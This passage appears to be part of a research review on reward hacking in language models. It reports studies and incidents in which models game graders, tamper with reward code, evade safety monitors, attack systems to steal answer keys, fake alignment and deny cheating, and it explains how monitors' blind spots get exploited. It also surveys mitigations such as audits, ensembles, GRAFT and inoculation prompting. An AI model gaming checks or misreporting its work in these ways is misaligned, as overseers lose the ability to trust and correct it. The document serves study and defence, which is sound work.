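The late version was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to be rewarded. An evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty would therefore have made the late version look safer. A second test, which penalizes the model unless it falsifies a report for a regulator, showed the same pattern.

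To check the measurement, the team applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained two models to hack their rewards. The average grader gap was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to hack. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matches Redwood's view that this model had learned a weaker tendency to hack.

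The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the authority it had learned to please. The gaps were smaller for the copy trained to please users, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

These checks are good evidence that the gap measures whose preferences a model follows, at least in coding style. But the method depends on the model treating invented documents as real, and more capable models may recognize them as fake. The o3 results come from one company's training run, before any safety training, so they don't show how strongly released models seek reward.

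The results also don't settle whether the model wants reward for its own sake or pleases graders to protect some other goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. The definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both cases. But the results do suggest that Turner's argument isn't enough to dismiss the concern. Reward need not become a goal, but in this run the model's behaviour increasingly depended on what it thought would be rewarded.

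### How learned cheating spreads

Researchers have also asked whether a model that learns to cheat in one setting will misbehave in others. In Anthropic's 2024 study, a model was trained on a series of tasks that each rewarded some form of dishonesty. An early task rewarded agreeing with a user's political views, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to its own reward code, which they had never trained it to tamper with.

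The model tampered in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and tried to hide the change in seven of them. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials, compared with about 137 cases expected at the first model's rate. Later training the first model not to flatter users made tampering much less common but didn't eliminate it. The researchers had told the model that it was in training and given it a private space to plan, so the study shows that such a progression is possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

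MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much broader effect in November 2025. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) explains that the team first taught a model about reward hacks through invented documents, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and engaged in sabotage. This is called *emergent misalignment* because the training didn't reward these other behaviours. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that further training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

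In August 2026 Anthropic described a model that behaved badly in a narrower range of situations. The company had deliberately trained this model, which was about the size of its Opus models, on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated security tests, the model attacked systems it had no permission to access in order to steal an answer key. It would also tamper with its reward function, evade safety monitoring, and give dangerous advice to satisfy a grader. Before this training, it had never made an unauthorised attack in these tests.

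Yet the model appeared aligned when no grader was evident and no misconduct would earn a high reward. The researchers did not find it trying to preserve itself, sabotage research, or gain reward beyond the current task. Its written reasoning often showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. This pattern looks more like reward-seeking than general malice. It is hard to detect because the model did well on ordinary alignment tests.

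Some of the simulations were based on a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had already been exploiting one of the company's internal systems for more than two months. When OpenAI discovered this, it fixed the weaknesses but continued the training, which may have reinforced the behavior. Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents of this kind.

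Attempts outside Anthropic to reproduce the broad misalignment have given weaker results. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on many coding tasks where cheating was possible, without first teaching them about the hacks. Both models learned to cheat, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. They also cheated more on some new tasks. But their scores stayed near zero on the six misalignment tests from the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, except on one test that Kimi K2.5 had sometimes failed before training.

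The pair also tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling the models during training that reward hacking was forbidden and evil. The models cheated less for a while, then more again, but still showed no other misconduct.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks and a slight tendency to use them, not a general drive for reward. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried one trick and stopped, or failed to look for a weakness they could have exploited. This fits Turner's argument better than the o3 results do. But Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they may not have trained the models long enough, and nearly all their tasks involved software.

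A team at the UK AI Security Institute got results in between. As Yudelson and Ivanov describe the work, models from the Olmo-3 and gpt-oss families reliably learned to cheat, but other misconduct appeared in only some models and runs. Even where the effect was strongest, the average misalignment score was only about 4% to 12% and varied a lot between runs.

Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them directly on bad examples, so the difference probably isn't due to these models being incapable of it. The invented documents may matter more, since they could teach a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. But the institute's team also used such documents and got inconsistent results, so they can't be the whole explanation.

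Cheating can also spread between models without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their work. When they knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

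Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had previously seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty. Because the agents differed only in what they had seen, this is good evidence that exposure alone can spread cheating, although it doesn't show that their underlying goals changed.

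### How often released models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table gives four scores from the tracker's front page and four more from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

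| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences mean little, because the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between 1% and 60% is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than fooling a judge. For example, it includes an agent that was asked to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was still using.

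Other tests give very different rates. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on five OpenAI and Anthropic models that attempted security tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the share of attempts that involved cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not acknowledge cheating when asked.

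The same month, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of the passes by 22 models on another set of security tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Earlier audits of security benchmarks had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. A cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks and how cheating was defined.

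Task difficulty is one reason for the variation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts. Some models hardly ever cheated on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions. The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Of the studies that Rogero reviews, two found that they generally do, each with an exception for one family of models, and a third found the opposite.

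A low rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) added a sentence to one task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, so it doesn't show how much recognition affects Gray Swan's scores. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its cheating rate on that test will understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

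## How a judge's errors can be found and corrected

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from a training record whether a model is exploiting its judge if the judge's verdicts are the record's only evidence about correctness. This is true even when the training software has saved every problem, answer and verdict, along with every change to the model's parameters.

### What the verdicts alone can't show

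Suppose a judge tests programs that are supposed to sort lists. It accepts programs that really sort, but also programs that return three lists stored in their code. Now imagine a second world with the same tests, in which the customer only ever wanted those three lists, so every accepted program is correct. Training goes the same way in both worlds:

1. It starts from the same model. If both worlds also use the same random numbers, the model gets the same first problem and writes the same program.
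2. The judge runs the same tests and returns the same verdict.
3. The training software makes the same update, because it uses only the verdict.
4. The next step therefore starts from the same model again, and so on until training ends.

The two records are identical, so a detector that reads only the record raises an alarm in both worlds or in neither. It therefore either gives a false alarm in the world without errors or misses the errors in the other. If the detector makes random choices, its chance of catching the errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

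Knowing that some accepted programs are wrong isn't enough to identify which ones. The record would be the same whether the stored lists or the sorting programs were wrong, so any guess about a particular program would be right in one case and wrong in the other. For the same reason, no training rule that uses only the record can guarantee *selective control*, which means making accepted errors rarer without making correct answers rarer. An update that discourages stored lists achieves this if the stored lists are wrong, but if the sorting programs are wrong, it makes correct answers rarer and accepted errors more common.

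The proof assumes that the judge never changes, that it accepts every correct answer, and that nobody uses any other knowledge of what is correct. If the developer adds tests during training, the new verdicts may separate programs that the old tests treated alike. Letting the judge reject some correct answers doesn't make errors easier to detect, because it only adds possible worlds. It also makes errors harder to correct, because total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer, if the model loses correct answers that the judge was rejecting.

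Outside knowledge makes the biggest difference. Anyone who knows what sorting is can rule out the world in which the stored lists are correct. Helff and colleagues relied on knowing that a real rule doesn't depend on names when they renamed the trains in their puzzles. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every task, but a monitor can still work on a particular one. Checks before training also need outside knowledge. Measuring selection error requires pairs in which someone knows the better outcome, and calculating exposure requires a list of wrong patterns to look for.

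### Auditing some of the accepted answers

An *audit* establishes whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct a model while it trains. Let g be the direction in which moving the parameters raises the share of accepted answers fastest, and let h be the direction that raises the share of accepted errors fastest, as estimated from the audits. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of h from each update. But all the answers share parameters, so this can make correct answers rarer too. The researchers therefore remove the part of h that would change the acceptance rate:

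correction = −λ (h − (g·h / |g|²) g)

where λ sets the strength. For small steps, this *projected* correction leaves the share of accepted answers where the ordinary update would have put it. If the judge accepts every correct answer, any reduction in accepted errors then comes with an equal increase in correct answers.

The proof that errors become rarer assumes that audits cover all the model's errors and that the correction outweighs the judge's rewards. In practice, auditing a random sample can be enough. If a program audits a quarter of the accepted answers, it counts each error it finds four times, which keeps the estimate of h right on average but makes it noisier.

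Moya and colleagues tried this on their digit-replacement task, in which the judge checks only the last two digits:

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Judge's verdicts only | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |
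| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The audits made a large difference. The projection didn't improve the final result, but it made the model improve sooner. With full auditing, correctness after five of the 20 rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it.

How much work auditing would take is harder to judge from this experiment. Each run produced only 320 answers, so even the lower rate, which averaged 72 audits, checked more than one answer in five. The audits were also never wrong, and because the program chose answers at random, any kind of error could eventually be audited. In a separate simulation with a fixed set of audited answers, accepted errors remained common when the set covered few of them.

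### Buying correct answers for some problems

A developer without an answer key can buy the correct answers to some problems and use the model's majority vote on the rest. *When Self-Belief Misleads* asks which answers are worth buying. Its measure, the *corrective advantage gap*, compares the advantages Aᵢ that the correct answer would give with the advantages Ãᵢ that the vote gives:

gap = √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

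Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the question about the divisors of 360, answering 20 four times, 24 three times and 18 once. The vote rewards 20, and the gap is 5.3. If the model never gave the correct answer, 24, the gap would be only 2.8. Checking attempts against the correct answer would then stop training from rewarding 20, but there would be no correct attempt to reward.

Calculating the gap requires the correct answer, so the paper's method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. It trains two small networks on the correct answers obtained so far. One predicts whether a vote is right, and the other predicts the gap if the vote is wrong. CARE keeps the votes that the first network rates most likely to be right. Among the other problems, it obtains correct answers for those with the largest predicted gaps and discards the rest. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks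 for three model sizes.

| Source of the reference answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% bought according to how scattered the model's answers are, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| CARE, 20% bought | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

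Buying a fifth of the answers, chosen at random or by the model's uncertainty, helped little or not at all because wrong votes on the other problems still caused collapse. Much of CARE's advantage seems to come from discarding bad votes. When the researchers used the true gap to choose which answers to buy but kept every other vote, the largest model scored only 39.5. Other methods also did better when trained on the bought answers alone.

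### Adding more judges

Because correct answers are hard to obtain, developers often average the scores of several automatic judges, called an *ensemble*. Averaging cancels errors that the judges make independently, but not errors that they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that fits the judges' average reward. If all the judges overrate long answers, adding more like them only makes the policy fit that bias more closely.

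*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error shared by the judges doesn't affect which answer wins if it shifts the scores of all answers to a question equally, so the learner can exploit only shared errors that favour some answers over others.

Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models. The ensembles worked best when their members started from separately pretrained language models, rather than differing only in later training. Even these ensembles didn't stop reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes.

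A simple formula estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge configurations, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing judge.

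Unanimous mistakes are the hardest to find because the judges don't disagree on them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Penalties on drift from the starting model use no knowledge of correctness, but Moya and colleagues show that they can still limit how much accepted errors increase. If the KL divergence from the starting model is K nats, the share of accepted errors differs from the starting model's by at most √(K/2). At 0.02 nats this is 10 percentage points, so a model that started with 1% accepted errors can have at most 11%.

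The penalty limits how much training changes the model, but not whether the change makes it better or worse. A model may stay within the limit and still become less accurate. If training has already made the model more accurate than its starting point, pulling it back toward that point reduces its accuracy.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking relative to a trusted base policy. They call a reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. A policy that optimises the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the motorway example, average speed correlates with short journeys under typical human driving. A policy that stops cars on the slip road is hacking because their journeys take longer than human drivers' would. Unlike the definition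 by Skalse and colleagues, this one concerns the policy that training actually produces and sets a threshold for what counts as bad.

The correlation is itself knowledge about the true reward, so it can support a guarantee. Let each gain be the increase in average reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. If the correlation is r, it follows that

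true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which becomes large when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the lower limit is −0.25, so hacking is possible again. A developer also has to know the correlation, and measuring it takes some observations of the true reward.

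### Putting the hack into words

People can apply what they know about a task only if they can see what a model has learned. Parameters are hard to read, so *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) leaves them unchanged and improves the model's written instructions instead. One language model attempts the tasks, and another reads the attempts and their rewards and proposes new instructions. The program keeps the new instructions as a candidate if they earn more reward.

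Researchers tried this with three flawed rewards. One rewarded wrong answers to multiple-choice questions whenever the question contained a hint towards them. Another rewarded agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user trusted AI. The third, used in a word puzzle, let a model mislead the grader by leaving out the self-criticism the user had asked for.

Instructions that produced frequent hacking usually described the hack openly, and did so more consistently than the written reasoning of models that had learned similar hacks through reinforcement learning. After another language model deleted the lines describing the hack, the proxy reward fell, the true reward rose, and hacking became less common. This shows that a known hack is easy to delete, but the researchers had told the model which hack to remove, so a reviewer might not always recognise one without that help.

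The method has other limits. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. The instructions may also omit a bad habit the model already had. The researchers deliberately chose hacks that need no written reasoning, where reading a model's reasoning is least useful. The method's advantage over reading the reasoning may therefore disappear for complicated hacks. Even so, a developer could use the method to find and repair flaws in a reward before training a model on it.

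### Why penalising detected hacks can backfire

Penalising the hacks that a monitor detects can teach a model to use the ones it misses, as Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. In one of their tasks, a model earns 1 point for saying that a banana is yellow and a mistaken bonus of 0.1 for using certain words. The monitor detects "actually" but misses "indeed". If the penalty were 0.5, "A banana is actually yellow" would earn 0.6, while "A banana is indeed yellow" would earn 1.1, more than the plain answer. A model trained with such a penalty learned to say "indeed" consistently.

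The same thing happened with Qwen3-8B on the programming version of the Countdown puzzle. The monitor could detect only one hack, in which the model replaced the tests with ones that always pass. When penalised for this, the model stopped doing it, but in about 26% of attempts it removed one of the puzzle's constraints from the test, which the monitor did not detect.

The team's alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor mainly to decide which parameters an answer updates, not to change its reward. It adds two groups of new neurons, *retain* and *forget*, to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Both groups are active while the model attempts the main tasks. Flagged answers update only the forget group, and all other answers update both. After training, the developer deletes the forget group. Some of the training uses the retain group alone, so that the model can work without the forget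 group. For the Countdown model, this part used other programming problems without the loophole. For simpler tasks such as the banana question, it used the same task and did penalise flagged answers, though on far fewer answers than ordinary training with a penalty.

On the Countdown puzzle, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. Afterwards, hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero, and on a version where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than at the start. The separation matters, because about 22% of attempts still involved hacking when the researchers updated both groups on every answer and then deleted one.

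One likely reason for the result is that the model had little to gain from new hacks, because the detected one already earned full reward. But this can't explain GRAFT's success in some of the smaller tasks, where the model used undetected hacks throughout training. The forget group may also have learned features common to several hacks, so that deleting it removed all of those hacks, though Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence for this.

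GRAFT often left models worse at the intended task than a penalty did, possibly because the forget group had learned useful things too. It also fails if the undetected hacks have nothing in common with what that group learns from detected ones. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and simple monitors with known blind spots. The researchers chose tasks where penalties fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

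A larger test used supervised learning to train Qwen3-32B on programming solutions. Half of the solutions cheated, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When they then explicitly asked the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest solutions cheated on about 30%. The difference is large, but the researchers trained only one model with each method. Without the request to cheat, most methods had cheating rates below about 5%.

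A version of gradient routing without labels seems to be less effective. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that preparing one group of parameters in advance with artificial examples of hacking suppressed about 63% of the hacking. Methods with labelled examples suppressed nearly all of it.

### Asking for the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* means instructing a model to use a hack during training and removing the instruction afterwards. A model that cheats under this prompt is following instructions, so training is less likely to make it cheat when nobody asks. In one prompt from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the model is told that cheating will help the developers find weaknesses in their training environments.

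In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, two models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the instruction and hardly ever without it. Ward and colleagues got a weaker result with the same puzzle and a different setup. Inoculation prompting reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than it did with GRAFT. In a variant where only half the prompts allowed hacking, the two methods did about equally well.

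The instruction has to be in the prompt while the model learns. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, training on invented documents did not inoculate models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking.

A user might also later write something similar to the instruction and bring the behaviour back. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) therefore replaces the instruction with a trained token that ordinary text can't reproduce. Two of three models then wrote fixed answers to software tests far less often than after ordinary inoculation. But a typed description of the trick still brought the behaviour back in two of the three, and every model showed less of it with GRAFT than with the token. On another task, models were more likely to agree with wrong answers after training with the token than after ordinary inoculation.

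*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling the training data with the kind of evaluation that produced the reward. This is meant to teach a model how its behaviour should change as evaluation improves, so that it behaves well when the label describes a stronger evaluation than any it trained on. The evidence so far comes from two deliberately small experiments.

### Who judges the judge

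An auditor can make mistakes, and so can whoever supplies the correct answers or writes the monitor. Checking their work takes another judge, whose work may also need checking. One way to shorten this chain of checks is to give each judge an easier task.

*Decomposition* splits a judgement into parts that a weaker judge can handle, such as the steps of a proof or the criteria in a rubric. It works only if correct judgements of the parts combine into a correct judgement of the whole. In the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers met more of the criteria but got worse overall, so someone still has to check the list of parts.

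In *debate*, one model criticises another's answer in front of the judge. If an answer about the divisors of 360 uses a wrong factorisation, a critic can point to it, and the judge only has to multiply the factors to check. But the critic may make the same mistake and raise no objection, or a persuasive critic may talk the judge out of a correct verdict. Moya and colleagues cite 2026 work by Kenton and colleagues, who report that training with debate reduced reward hacking. Ward and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that models trained against a language-model judge can learn to trick it by impersonating it.

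Another approach is to expect the everyday judge to make errors and use a slower test to correct them. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern describes systems with two levels of learning. The inner level learns quickly from convenient measures that may mislead. The outer level learns slowly from results that matter in themselves, such as death or bankruptcy. For example, a company can manage its staff by the number of daily users, but it will eventually fail if those users never bring in a profit.

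Gwern's example from machine learning is a 2018 DeepMind project in which 30 agents learned to play capture the flag. Within a game, each agent learned from frequent rewards for events such as capturing flags. Between games, a program replaced the agents that won least with altered copies of the more successful agents and their internal rewards. An agent could score many points and still lose because it didn't cooperate, but its way of scoring points would then die out.

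The essay acknowledges that bankruptcy gives one bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions, so it hardly shows which were wrong. Selection also improves a population only if successful members can copy themselves accurately. Companies, unlike software, can't do this, which may be why they don't steadily improve over the generations. A large company can also take decades to fail, doing harm all the while.

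Profit and survival are also proxies unless they are what the designers want. In capture the flag, winning was the aim, so the outer test couldn't reward the wrong thing. But a chatbot that flatters its users may be more profitable than an honest one, and selecting by profit would then favour flattery. The outer test also corrects a judge only after failures, so it offers little protection against a mistake too serious to make even once.
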